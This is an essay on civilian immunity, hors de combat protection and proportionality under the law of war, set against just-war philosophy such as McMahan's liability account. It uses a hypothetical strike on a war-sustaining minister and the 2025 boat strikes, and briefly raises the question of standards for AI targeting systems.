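# Civilian immunity, liability to attack, and the standard AI targeting should follow

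## Who may be attacked under the law of war, and what is in dispute

Under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, each side in an armed conflict may deliberately attack most enemy soldiers, but not those who have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or suffered disabling wounds. Nobody may deliberately attack civilians unless, and only while, they take a direct part in the fighting. This rule is called civilian immunity. Philosophers disagree about whether the moral rules on who may be attacked match the legal ones, and their disagreement now bears on software that selects targets.

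Suppose a state has invaded its neighbour without a just cause. One of its government ministers pressed for the invasion knowing the harm it would do, and he holds together the politicians who keep it going. He does not belong to or command any armed force, and he does not plan military operations. The defenders learn that if he died, his colleagues would sue for peace within days, which would save thousands of lives. They have a drone that could kill him on a country road with nobody else nearby.

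The law forbids the strike on the minister, but it allows the defenders to bomb a barracks full of the conscripts he sent to the front, even at night. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), soldiers may lawfully be attacked while queuing for food, playing sport or sleeping. The conscripts had far less to do with the war than the minister did, and some of them may have wanted no part in it. The dispute is over whether morality also forbids killing the minister.

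### Civilians and the loss of protection

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, is the fullest treaty statement of the rules. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits making the civilian population or any individual civilian the object of attack. It also prohibits reprisals against civilians, and a party must meet its own obligations even if the enemy violates the rules.

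Article 50 of the Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is outside the armed forces, outside the militias and resistance groups that belong to a warring party, and not among the inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. For civil wars, *Civilian person*, an entry in the legal casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), similarly defines civilians as all those who belong neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group. Neither definition depends on guilt, influence or enthusiasm for the war, so a minister has the same status as an infant. Under Article 4 of the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, the third of the 1949 conventions, war correspondents and supply contractors who travel with an army become prisoners of war on capture, even though Article 50 counts them as civilians.

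Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who lays a mine loses his immunity by doing so and regains it when his participation ends. It is hard to say which acts count, since neither the Geneva Conventions nor their Additional Protocols define direct participation, as an ICRC background paper (2006) pointed out. The ICRC later published guidance, but the United States reads the exception more broadly. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), a law journal article on the American manual, illustrates the ICRC's approach with support troops. An enemy may attack a supply clerk in a state's army at almost any time, but on the ICRC's analysis, a person who does similar work for an insurgent group is generally not a lawful target until he directly participates in hostilities.

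The minister's case assumes that his speeches and votes fall short of direct participation on any of these readings. That assumption is fair, because if political support for a war counted as taking part in hostilities, party members, newspaper editors and a large part of the electorate would lose their immunity. The case also depends on his commanding nobody, because a leader within the military chain of command might not count as a civilian at all.

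Where there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires an attacker to treat that person as one. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, from a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, quotes the US Department of Defense's earlier view that customary law contains no such presumption, and that a presumption would demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the department reversed this position in 2023, and that decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This may still be a weaker rule than the treaty's, because some information can point towards a military target while plenty of doubt remains. These rules on doubt do not affect the minister,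 whose identity is known, but they matter a great deal for an unknown man with a shovel, seen from the air beside a road at night.

### People who are out of the fight

Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This covers people in the power of the enemy, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. Customary law adds people left defenceless by shipwreck. The protection lasts only as long as the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape.

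Article 41 protects anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat, so failing to notice is not in itself a defence. What he should recognise depends on the information reasonably available to him at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on the law governing autonomous weapons, compares infantry clearing a trench with a helicopter crew supporting them from above. The infantry can hear a wounded man scream and can look at him before they fire, while the crew usually can do neither. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target.

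The Third Geneva Convention also protects prisoners from the moment they fall into enemy hands until their final release, and they cannot renounce the rights it gives them. Article 13 requires humane treatment at all times, prohibits any unlawful act by the detaining state that causes a prisoner's death, and bans reprisals against prisoners. In civil wars, Article 3 forbids the murder of fighters who have laid down their arms and any execution without the judgment of a regular court. The Protocol requires captors to release prisoners they cannot evacuate from the fighting.

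Prisoners have the same protection whatever they did before capture. This covers both an officer who ordered a massacre and the clerk who typed his orders. Their captors may put the officer on trial, but they may not execute him without one.

### Harm to bystanders

The rules so far concern the people an attacker aims at. But many civilian deaths in war are side effects of attacks on military targets, and the Protocol limits these with a rule of proportionality. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander may therefore order a strike knowing that it will kill civilians, so long as the target is military, he has done what he feasibly can to reduce the harm, and the expected harm is not excessive.

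Proportionality never makes it lawful to aim at a civilian, however much good his death would do. So the defenders cannot justify targeting the minister by the thousands of lives his death would save. But if he visited a command bunker near the front, they could bomb the bunker, foreseeing that he would die in it. They would then have to count his death as harm to be weighed against the attack's military advantage. This seems morally backwards, since his death is the one result of the raid that would end the war.

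Article 57 adds precautions, most of them addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must give civilians effective advance warning where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

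### Which rules bind states outside the Protocol

As a treaty, the Protocol binds only the states that join it. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, a book on nuclear weapons and the law of war, gives the number of parties as 174. The United States, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not ratified it. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the main American objection was to Article 1(4), which deals with non-state actors, rather than to the targeting rules.

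Most of those rules also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law. Dinstein, in *Distinction and Loss of Civilian Protection in International Armed Conflicts*, calls distinction undeniably part of custom and ranks no principle of this body of law above it. The ICRC surveyed the whole of customary humanitarian law. Henckaerts presents the results in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, and they match the Protocol closely on every point but one.

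| Rule | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants | Article 48 | Rule 1 |
| Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part | Article 51(3) | Rule 6 |
| In doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Article 50(1) | None among the rules on distinction |
| No attack on persons hors de combat | Article 41 | Rule 47 |
| No excessive incidental harm | Article 51(5)(b) | Rule 14 |
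| Precautions in attack | Article 57 | Rules 15 to 21 |

The survey treats these customary rules as applying in civil wars as well as wars between states, though slightly less firmly for Rule 21, on choosing the target that endangers civilians least. The list can be challenged, because practice must be extensive and virtually uniform to create custom, and Henckaerts concedes that no mathematical threshold defines "extensive". But the rules that decide the minister's case are well established. The United States itself accepts as custom that civilians are immune from attack and lose that immunity by participating directly in hostilities. The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt is less well established, even after the United States changed its position.

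### Going to war and fighting in it

The minister's war is illegal. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force against another only with the authority of the Security Council or in self-defence, alone or with allies, against an armed attack. This modern law on going to war, *jus ad bellum*, treats the parties unequally because only the aggressor is in the wrong. The rules on targets belong to a separate body of law on conduct within war, *jus in bello*, which treats the parties alike. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017) quotes the preamble of the Protocol, under which the rules apply regardless of the origin of the conflict or the causes for which the parties fight. The invading minister therefore has the same immunity as his counterpart in the country he invaded.

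The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Laws of War*, finds this separation curious. In domestic law and ordinary morality, a mugger does not gain a right of self-defence when his victim hits back. Early just war writers likewise judged each soldier's conduct by principles that also applied outside war. That changed as states came to be seen as the real parties to war. By the nineteenth century a state could lawfully go to war as a matter of policy, and the law mainly governed how wars were fought. The law on going to war revived after 1945, but the two sides were still treated equally. Many philosophers defend this equality as a moral truth too, calling it the moral equality of combatants, but McMahan rejects it.

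### Desert, liability and lesser evil

If morality does permit the strike on the minister, something more than his guilt must justify killing him. McMahan's account of when one person may intentionally harm another explains what else is needed.

One possible ground for harming a person is desert. If he deserves harm, there is a reason to harm him that does not depend on any further good that might result. If the minister deserved to suffer for what he did, he still deserves it after the war, even if he is living quietly abroad with no prospect of returning to power. Desert is the basis of retributive punishment, and courts ordinarily determine what someone deserves.

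A person is liable to attack when, through his own conduct, he has lost the right not to be attacked for a particular defensive purpose. The harm must serve that purpose or another beyond the harm itself, such as compensating a victim. McMahan calls this a condition of instrumental efficacy. Suppose the minister's deputy is just as committed to the war and would take over by the evening. The minister would be just as guilty, but killing him would not stop the war, so he is not liable to be killed for that purpose. Liability is also narrower than guilt because a person may lose his right only against one kind of harm, inflicted for one reason and by certain people. It is based on fairness in distributing harm that somebody must suffer. If either the minister or the people his army is shelling must die, it is unjust to let the loss fall on those who did nothing to bring it about. How much responsibility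 it takes to become liable, and for what, is a large and separate question.

The third ground is lesser evil. Suppose the minister's car has a driver who took the job last week and has nothing to do with the war. He neither deserves to be killed nor is liable to be killed, so the strike would wrong him. A defender of the strike could argue only that it prevents harm so much greater than his death that killing him is justified. Because the driver keeps his right to life, this argument must meet a much higher standard than one based on liability.

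McMahan also mentions the informed consent of the person harmed, but the minister has not consented. Liability fits the original case best of the remaining grounds. It does not require the defenders to have a right to punish anyone, and it does not treat the minister as an innocent man sacrificed for the greater good. It does require them to be right about what he did and to predict correctly what his death would achieve. His death may achieve little if another politician replaces him.

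A captured war criminal may deserve severe punishment, but killing him while he is disarmed in a camp would usually prevent no harm. On these terms, he is no longer liable to defensive killing, whatever he has done. The hard cases are those in which keeping him alive endangers his captors.

### What is in dispute

One question is whether morality ever permits a deliberate attack on a civilian or prisoner whom the law protects. McMahan's answer depends on sharply separating law from morality. People design law for a purpose, but he thinks morality is mostly discovered and holds whether or not it is convenient. In his view, the law of war must for now differ fundamentally from the morality of war, though the long-term aim should be to bring them together. He could therefore hold that the minister is morally liable to attack and that the law is still right to forbid the attack.

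Others refuse to give up immunity as a moral rule. Lazar grants that the critics have damaged the standard philosophical defence of it, but he thinks the consequences of abandoning it are too serious to accept until every other defence has failed. If the minister is liable to attack because he contributed to an unjust war, people who paid taxes for it or voted for it may be liable too. Tamar Meisels, a political theorist, holds that the rules express a moral duty to protect defenceless people, even those who turn out to be guilty.

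The other question is whether law or morality should limit machines when the two give different answers. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the existing rules can govern autonomous weapons, because distinction limits how an armed force uses a weapon and does not ban the technology itself. On that view, the law already supplies a standard. But the law can be stricter or more permissive than morality. It protects an invading state's minister whom the defenders might be morally entitled to kill. It also lets the invading army's drones kill the defenders' recruits while they sleep, although on McMahan's view people who fight only to repel an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right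 to life.

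## Combatant status as a ground for killing and for protection

Many people think that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same moral status, just as they have the same status under the law of war. On their view, a soldier who fights by the rules does not wrong the enemy soldiers he kills, even if his own country should never have gone to war. McMahan has to refute the main argument for this moral equality of combatants before he can treat the minister as a possible target, because the same argument also supports civilian immunity.

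### Walzer's argument from danger

The best-known defence of equality is in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), by the American political theorist Michael Walzer. McMahan, in *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles*, collects the passages that carry the argument, which has four steps:

1. Everyone starts out immune. Nobody may make war on a person who has not surrendered or lost his rights through some act of his own.
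2. People who bear arms effectively lose their immunity, because they pose a danger to others.
3. Civilians pose no such danger, so they keep their immunity.
4. Soldiers on both sides endanger each other, whatever their cause. They have therefore all lost their immunity, and they may kill each other but not civilians.

Walzer accepts that a soldier defending his country has committed no crime. He loses his "title to life and liberty" simply by fighting.

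Writers in this tradition call civilians innocent in an older sense of the word, meaning harmless. It comes from the Latin *nocentes*, people who injure or do harm. *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan, 2004) uses this sense to answer the economist Uwe Reinhardt, who complained during the 2003 invasion of Iraq that talk of innocent civilians implied that dead enemy soldiers did not count. To deny that a soldier is innocent in this sense is only to say that he is dangerous, and his death may still be as great a loss as anyone's. Under this definition, a conscript who hates the war is not innocent, but the minister who pressed for the invasion is.

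The argument matches the law closely. It also suggests why a soldier who surrenders becomes immune again, since he is no longer a danger. It fits less well with the rule that soldiers may be attacked at any time. McMahan points to a military lawyer who tries to tighten her army's rules on opening fire and may make it less effective by doing so. A university scientist whose research improves weapons may contribute far more to the war, yet he is a civilian. Walzer answers that an army poses a single threat because its members train together, live on bases and act under discipline. McMahan replies that none of this shows that each member adds to the threat, according to the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji's account of the dispute in *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention* (2008).

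### The victim who fights back

McMahan's main objection is to step 2, and it builds on his point about the mugger whose victim hits back. If the mugger is trying to kill her and she endangers his life in return, Walzer's criterion implies that she has lost her right to life and he may kill her. Hobbes accepted that conclusion, but hardly anyone has since. Most people think she keeps all her rights, because she was entitled to fight back. A soldier resisting an invasion seems to be in her position.

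Walzer agrees about ordinary crimes. He says a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun commits murder, because a man with no right to rob the bank has no right to defend himself against its guards. He also calls aggressive war a crime, so he must explain how an invading soldier differs from the robber. He offers two differences.

One objection is that the robber chose to rob the bank, whereas states draft, deceive and pressure soldiers until they have little real choice. McMahan thinks this gives the soldier an excuse at best. An excuse reduces the blame, but the act is still wrong and its victim still had a right not to suffer it. On some theories, though, a soldier who reasonably but mistakenly believes his war is just acts permissibly. McMahan replies that few such beliefs are reasonable, because anyone about to kill strangers should check with great care whether he has good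 cause. Those theories would also justify a pilot who bombed a children's hospital that he reasonably took for an arms store.

The other difference is that war, unlike robbery, has rules. McMahan answers with a story that the philosopher Derek Parfit told about his mother. Bandits held up her boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their code allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Following this code did not make the robbery permissible.

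Even if step 2 were true, it would not clear every invading soldier of wrongdoing. An army that is at home, unmobilised and without plans for war endangers nobody, so an invader who starts the war by bombing it is attacking harmless people, which step 1 forbids. Yet the theory lets him kill the survivors once they have begun to mobilise. McMahan remarks that this makes the theory look like a quaint code of chivalry. If the troops counted as a threat all along because they would fight if attacked, many civilians would count as threats too.

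Benbaji answers McMahan with a case in which a small elite unit carries out a surprise invasion while the rest of its army is asleep in barracks. The sleeping soldiers enlisted when it was permissible to do so and knew nothing of the plan. The country under attack strikes back at the barracks. If McMahan says this is wrong because the sleepers have done nothing, he must forbid much of what defending armies do. If he says it is permissible, then on his view of self-defence the sleepers may not fight back when they wake, although they never had a chance to refuse to take part. Benbaji thinks they have lost the right not to be attacked, because they will presumably join the war, but keep a right to defend themselves, because they are not to blame for the danger they pose.

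The case damages McMahan's position, but it supports equality only for some soldiers. Benbaji acknowledges that it does not cover an invading soldier who is to blame for the threat he poses. It also does not explain why the defenders may kill new draftees who could not be trained before the war ends, since those draftees threaten no one.

### Consent, the state and useful rules

Soldiers do not always seem to give up their immunity voluntarily, the way boxers do when they step into the ring. McMahan gives the example of a young Pole who enlists to fight the Nazis when they invade his country in 1939. It seems absurd to say that by enlisting he agrees to let them kill him. He does put on a uniform, which marks him as a target, but McMahan says that he is upholding a useful convention under which soldiers shoot only at other soldiers. Like a parent who draws a predator away from her child,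 he draws fire away from everyone else without consenting to be killed.

If wearing a uniform signified consent, a Pole who refused on principle to consent to any part of the invasion could fight honourably only without one. The law would then condemn him as an unlawful combatant for fighting in the only way he honourably could.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka has a better version of the consent argument, in which people who volunteer for military service freely take on the status of soldiers and thereby accept that others may permissibly kill them in war. The Pole can accept this without wanting to be shot. The terms of his role are known, and some benefit him, such as the enemy's duty to keep him alive if he surrenders. But this argument does not cover conscripts, and it is doubtful even for the Pole, who chose to serve in response to an unjust invasion. McMahan also notes that even if the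 soldiers fully consented, the invaders would still wrong the civilians they kill as a side effect.

Another defence is that war is an act of states, with soldiers as their instruments. McMahan asks how people could gain permission to kill outsiders by forming political ties among themselves. If they could, their leaders should gain it too, and starting an aggressive war would be no more wrong than fighting in one. He also finds it absurd to hold only the German state or a few leaders responsible for killing millions of soldiers who fought the Nazis.

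The idea is also dangerous for civilians. Walzer often compares states to individuals with rights. When one person attacks another, the victim may strike any part of the attacker's body if necessary. McMahan argues that if a state is like a person and its citizens are like parts of its body, they should all lose their immunity when the state attacks.

A more modest appeal to the state, and one harder to dismiss, is that courts and armies do great good but cannot work if every judge or soldier acts only on orders he agrees with. A judge may therefore sometimes have to enforce a law he thinks unjust. McMahan grants that this argument has force but thinks it has limits. No judge may order the execution of someone he knows to be innocent, even if the legal system depends on obedience, and the invading soldier is likewise ordered to kill people who have done no wrong. McMahan also argues that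 if a country's institutions malfunction, its own citizens should suffer the consequences.

Benbaji adds that an invading soldier may owe protection to his own civilians, whom the defenders' lawful bombing also puts at risk. If he deserts, the war goes on and they have one fewer defender. This is a serious reason for him to stay at an air defence post near his home town. It is a much weaker reason to join the first attack across the border, though Benbaji thinks it can sometimes apply there too.

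A third defence is that the morality of war consists of the rules with the best results. Clear rules that protect civilians and prisoners, and let all soldiers fight each other, may well save more lives than any alternative. McMahan objects that war differs from other conflicts mainly in scale, so it is hard to see why a different morality should apply once it begins. Whether a killing was murder would then depend on exactly when the war had started. Anyone choosing the rules would also have to decide whether harm to an aggressor counts as much as harm to his victim. McMahan accepts that the law should treat both sides equally for now, largely because each side believes its cause is just. But even if a legal permission to kill the Pole is useful, that does not show that the Pole has lost his right to life.

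### The contractual defence

Benbaji and Daniel Statman try to explain how a soldier on the just side could have lost his right not to be killed. *Contractarianism and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a chapter setting out their kind of defence, begins by conceding a major point to McMahan, that without an agreement it is wrong for soldiers on the unjust side to kill those on the just side. On this view, a fair and useful agreement between states changes that.

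Benbaji (2011), in *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience*, breaks the argument into four premises:

- **Mutual benefit.** Equal rules for both sides protect individuals and decent states better than unequal rules would.
- **Fairness.** The rules do not result from unfair inequalities of power or welfare, and they do not create or maintain them.
- **Consent.** Soldiers accept these rules when they take on their role.
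- **Waiver.** If the other three premises are true, soldiers who accept the role give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers.

The case for mutual benefit starts from the absence of a world government to protect states. All decent states would be safer if they disarmed together, but they cannot rely on each other to do it. So they keep armies, which would be worse at deterring and resisting attack if soldiers first had to satisfy themselves that each war was just. States therefore allow one another to maintain obedient armies.

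The idea that people can lose a right by living under a fair rule has parallels outside war. In Benbaji's example, a man loses an unmarked item and cannot prove that it was his. Many legal systems let the finder keep it. The owner never agreed to give it away, but he has tacitly accepted a system of property rules that benefits everyone, including him.

The same reasoning applies to civilians. According to a review of their book *War by Agreement*, Benbaji and Statman accept that civilians who contribute substantially to an unjust war seem liable to attack before any agreement exists. On their account, states then agreed to ban all targeting of civilians to reduce the carnage. The minister is therefore morally immune, but only because states have agreed to spare people like him.

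McMahan disputes three of the premises. He thinks decent states would do better under a law that gave soldiers a duty to stay out of aggressive wars. He sees no evidence that soldiers accept a rule permitting unjust attacks on them, and he denies that accepting such a rule would make them lose their right to life. Benbaji replies that McMahan has not compared legal systems in the way needed to refute the claim of mutual benefit. Benbaji does not defend fairness in that essay because McMahan does not attack it.

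Benbaji and Statman use a weak sense of acceptance taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which people accept a rule if they are disposed to follow it and treat it as a standard. The review of *War by Agreement* objects that a dictator's subjects may accept his rule in this sense out of habit or self-interest while thinking it wrong. It is hard to see how such acceptance authorises him to sign away their right to life. Benbaji and Statman could reply that people accept only fair systems, but then most dictatorships would fall outside the agreement. Or they could say that a dictator's signature binds his people if decent people would have signed. But then his people would be bound even if he refused to sign, so his signature would make no difference.

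Ripstein (2022), in *Disagreement by War*, asks why a state would need other states to agree if it had the power to make otherwise unjustified killing permissible. He also doubts that any agreement could make such killing permissible.

The contract supports civilian immunity better than it supports the equality of soldiers. To spare the minister, the defending state only has to give up an option it would otherwise have had. It can promise that without taking away anyone's right to life, though the promise leaves the people the strike would have saved much worse off. Equality requires much more, because the Polish volunteer must have lost his right not to be killed by the men invading his country. Benbaji says common sense does not extend equality to cases as clear as Nazism, and his contract is between decent states.

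### Fighters who break the terms

Benbaji and Statman hold that the agreement remains in force when one side breaches it, and that its terms set out what the injured side may do in response. Others argue that people who fight outside the rules forfeit at least some of the protection the rules give. Governments have often made this argument by calling such people unlawful combatants.

Under the Hague Convention of 1907, fighters qualify as prisoners of war if they serve under a chain of command, wear a distinctive sign visible at a distance, carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. The convention does not use the term "unlawful combatant", which the legal scholar George Fletcher traces to a 1942 US Supreme Court case. Eight German infiltrators had landed in the United States and buried their uniforms, and the authorities caught them before they carried out any part of their mission.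 Six were swiftly tried and executed. Chief Justice Stone then justified the proceedings by arguing that the men were unlawful combatants. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration applied the category to detainees at Guantanamo Bay.

*Combatants* (Meisels 2007) defends the category of combatant on moral grounds. A fighter disguised as a farmer relies on his enemy's reluctance to shoot farmers, so he takes advantage of the rule he is breaking. He also endangers real farmers, because soldiers who cannot trust people in civilian clothes will start shooting at them. Meisels considers the second fault worse. She concludes that such fighters cannot claim the privileges of soldiers, such as the right to give an interrogator only name, rank and serial number. She also thinks it is permissible for their enemies to kill them at home or in bed.

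The historian Karma Nabulsi objects that this distinction favours states with regular armies over people resisting an occupation, who can rarely fight in the open. Meisels replies that a weak population needs the line between soldiers and civilians more than a strong army does. She admits that partisans who fought the Nazis in disguise were sometimes justified, but thinks they had to accept the risks of fighting without a soldier's rights.

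Meisels limits her argument in a way that governments using the label have not always respected. Following Statman, she distinguishes rules based on convention from rules based on strict moral grounds. The ban on killing an officer in a holiday hotel is a convention, since killing him there is no worse in itself than killing him at headquarters, and one side's breach can release the other from it. The ban on killing children is a strict moral rule, so it binds each side whatever the enemy does. Meisels places the basic rights of captives in this second group. Any captured fighter keeps the right to food, medical care and humane conditions, and the right not to be tortured or held indefinitely in secret.

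Losing a soldier's privileges does not make a captive attackable. Combatant status permits a person to fight, makes him a target until he is captured, and then gives him prisoner-of-war rights. A disguised fighter does not get the permission or the full rights. His enemy could attack him because he was fighting, and that reason no longer applies once he is disarmed and under guard. Fletcher compares failing to qualify as a lawful combatant to failing to write a valid will. The fighter does not get the legal result he wanted, but his failure does not give anyone a right to kill him.

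A bystander has even less to fear from the label if governments apply it correctly, because it describes people who fight. But it is difficult to find out who those people are. Fletcher noticed that President Bush's order on military tribunals was circular, because officials had to decide that a man was a terrorist before they could send him to the court that would decide whether he was one. Meisels agrees that a proper procedure should establish a detainee's status before he loses anything by it.

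She worries less about this with Israel's targeted killings, which by her figures left more than 187 Palestinians dead between September 2000 and the end of 2005. She says the leaders among the dead had publicly claimed responsibility for attacks. But she counts inciting and recruiting as direct participation in hostilities, along with planning and carrying out attacks. On that broad reading, a minister who persuaded his country to go to war might also be a lawful target.

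### The boat strikes of 2025

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean and killing people on board, saying the boats were smuggling drugs. The Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and it called the dead unlawful combatants. Critics, including the UN's human rights chief, said that smuggling is a matter for law enforcement and that the killings violated human rights law.

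The label cannot settle that dispute. On Meisels's account, it takes privileges away from people who are already fighting, so the administration first had to show that there was an armed conflict and that the crews were taking part in it. Walzer's criterion also helps the administration little. Drugs kill many people, but only after a series of sales and choices on land, and a man steering a cargo of cocaine is not bearing arms against anyone. If causing harm this indirectly were enough, many civilians in ordinary wars would lose their immunity.

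In November 2025, American newspapers reported that the first operation, on 2 September, had included a second strike that killed survivors of the first strike. The White House replied that the admiral in command had acted within the law to make sure the boat was destroyed and the threat removed.

The survivors' status matters much less here. If they were civilians, they had civilian immunity, and if they were enemy fighters, lawful or unlawful, they were hors de combat once they were shipwrecked and helpless. The Pentagon's own manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. A defender of the second strike would have to show that the survivors were still fighting, or that the wreck was a lawful target dangerous enough to justify killing the people clinging to it.

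## Liability: when a civilian could lose the right not to be attacked

If a Polish volunteer keeps his right to life while shooting at invaders, posing a danger is not enough to make a person liable to attack. McMahan thinks a person becomes liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, or more broadly for the wrong that gives the other side a just cause for war. This test makes almost every soldier in an invading army liable, but almost none of the soldiers resisting the invasion. Some civilians meet it too, because a person can be responsible for a threat that somebody else carries out.

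### Responsibility without danger

McMahan separates danger from responsibility with a science-fiction case. A villain kidnaps a sleeping woman and puts a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you until she has killed you. She may be horrified by what her body does, but she cannot stop it. Before she reaches you, the villain has an accident that leaves him on a respirator and unable to call her off. You can save yourself by shooting her or by escaping in the villain's car, but the car will run only on the battery that powers his respirator.

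The woman is dangerous and the villain no longer threatens anyone, but McMahan thinks that if you must kill one of them, it should be the villain, because he is the reason somebody has to die. He also thinks it would be wrong to shoot the woman even if you had no other way to survive, since she is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be. He concedes that this second claim goes against common sense. The claim matters little in war, because nearly all soldiers have some control over what they do.

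Responsibility in McMahan's sense does not require blame. A conscript may have a full excuse if his government lied to him or threatened his family, but unlike the woman, he made a choice. *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* (McMahan, 2024) gives an example with even less fault. A careful driver takes her well-maintained car out for pleasure. It malfunctions and swerves towards a man having a picnic, and a soldier nearby can save him only by blowing up the car. McMahan holds that the driver is liable to be killed because she chose to do something optional that she knew carried a tiny risk to others, whereas the picnicker did nothing to create the danger. He says many people, though certainly not all, share this intuition.

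McMahan's main historical example of civilian liability involves far more fault. In 1954 executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the Eisenhower administration to organise and direct a coup against the democratic government of Guatemala. That government had nationalised some of the company's uncultivated land to help peasants, and the regime the coup installed gave it back. McMahan calls this a paradigm of an unjust war. He thinks the executives bore at least as much responsibility for the killing as the soldiers who did it. He concludes that attacking the executives would have been permissible, other things being equal, if it would have been as effective in preventing the coup as attacking soldiers, and that it might even have been preferable if fewer people had to die.

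That condition is hard to meet. Once the executives had persuaded the administration, killing them might have changed nothing, because the US government was running the operation by then.

### Narrow and wide proportionality

McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, lists six things that help determine whether a person is liable, and to how much harm:

1. The wrongful harm to be expected unless someone harms this person, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.
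2. How much the person contributes causally to that harm.
3. Whether the harm is foreseeable and, if so, whether the person contributes to it intentionally, recklessly or negligently.
4. How far any excuse reduces the person's responsibility.
5. Whether other people are more responsible, and by how much.
6. How much harming the person would reduce the expected harm.

The fifth item makes liability comparative, meaning that it depends on the person's own conduct, what others have done, and what choices are left. If two people are in danger and one must die, a very slight difference in responsibility can settle which one it should be.

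A slight difference in responsibility matters less when people can share the harm. Suppose that a man who is barely responsible for the situation will paralyse you unless you paralyse him. You could leave him the use of his arms, but you would then lose a finger. McMahan thinks you must accept losing the finger. If the man were fully to blame, you would be allowed to paralyse him completely and keep your finger.

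Narrow proportionality limits how much harm may be done to people who are liable to some harm. McMahan applies it to the 1991 war over Kuwait, where every Iraqi soldier was defending an unjust conquest. The Republican Guard were well-paid volunteers loyal to the regime, while many conscripts served because of threats against them and their families. He thinks the coalition was permitted to use whatever force was necessary against the Guard but may have had to take greater risks to spare the conscripts.

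Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable to it. In the strike on the minister, narrow proportionality applies to the minister's death and wide proportionality to the death of his new driver. The legal rule on incidental harm resembles wide proportionality, but it counts harm to every civilian. McMahan's version counts harm to anyone who is not liable to it, which may include some enemy soldiers, and leaves out harm to which civilians are liable.

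These distinctions lead to three conditions for deliberately attacking a civilian. The civilian must bear significant responsibility for the unjust war, the attack must make an important contribution to the just cause, and it must not do disproportionate harm to innocent people.

### Five civilians

The minister meets all three conditions on the facts given earlier, but it matters how his death would end the war. If the government would collapse because nobody else could hold it together, the strike would work by removing his contribution. If his colleagues would give in because they feared being next, the strike would use his death to frighten them. McMahan calls this second kind of killing opportunistic and thinks liability to it requires more, perhaps a significant degree of blame. The minister is probably blameworthy enough.

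A banker who knowingly arranged the loans that paid for an invasion is responsible for a great deal of harm, but if the army has already spent the money, killing him will not deprive it of any weapons. He could be liable to attack if he were still supplying money that the army could not replace in time. Even then, the defenders would have to stop the payments without killing him if they could, for example by getting foreign banks to freeze his accounts.

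**The weapons scientist.** Lazar's *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010) describes a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man without knowing that he plans to attack his former boss. She is blameless, but on McMahan's account she is minimally responsible for the attack because she knew that people sometimes misuse guns. A scientist whose published research went into missiles ten years later is in a similar position, and killing her now would not remove the missiles. But she may be nearly as liable as the minister if she is correcting the guidance system of missiles aimed at the defenders' cities, knows what they are for, and has skills that nobody else on the project has.

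A munitions worker fills shells on a production line with hundreds of other people. She knows that the shells will kill, but her share of the work is small and the factory can replace her by the next morning, so killing her alone would achieve almost nothing. Strawser notes in *Walking the Tightrope of Just War* that Walzer and the philosopher Thomas Nagel both thought an army could attack munitions workers at work but not at home. McMahan's criterion does not directly support that distinction, since her responsibility is the same in both places. The place matters only because a raid on the factory would also destroy shells and machines. If the defenders can bomb the factory at night while it is empty, they do not need to kill the workers.

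**The voter.** McMahan points out that people vote on many issues, often when no war is in prospect, and that one vote almost never changes the result. Usually only a small part of a voter's taxes goes to the war, and the rest pays for many worthwhile things. McMahan thinks people are justified in paying their taxes and that a justified act cannot make anyone liable to attack. A voter also does not become liable by failing to protest, because her silence does not cause the war and protesting against every wrong her government commits would take more time than a full-time job.

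So the criterion makes far fewer civilians liable to attack than the phrase "responsible for an unjust war" might suggest. Liability also depends on facts that an attacker will seldom know, such as whether the banker's next payment is replaceable.

### How much fault or help is enough

Arneson (2006), in *Just Warfare Theory and Noncombatant Immunity*, gives more weight to blame. His principle is that "fault forfeits first". If an innocent person's life is wrongfully threatened and somebody has to die, it is better that someone significantly to blame for the situation dies.

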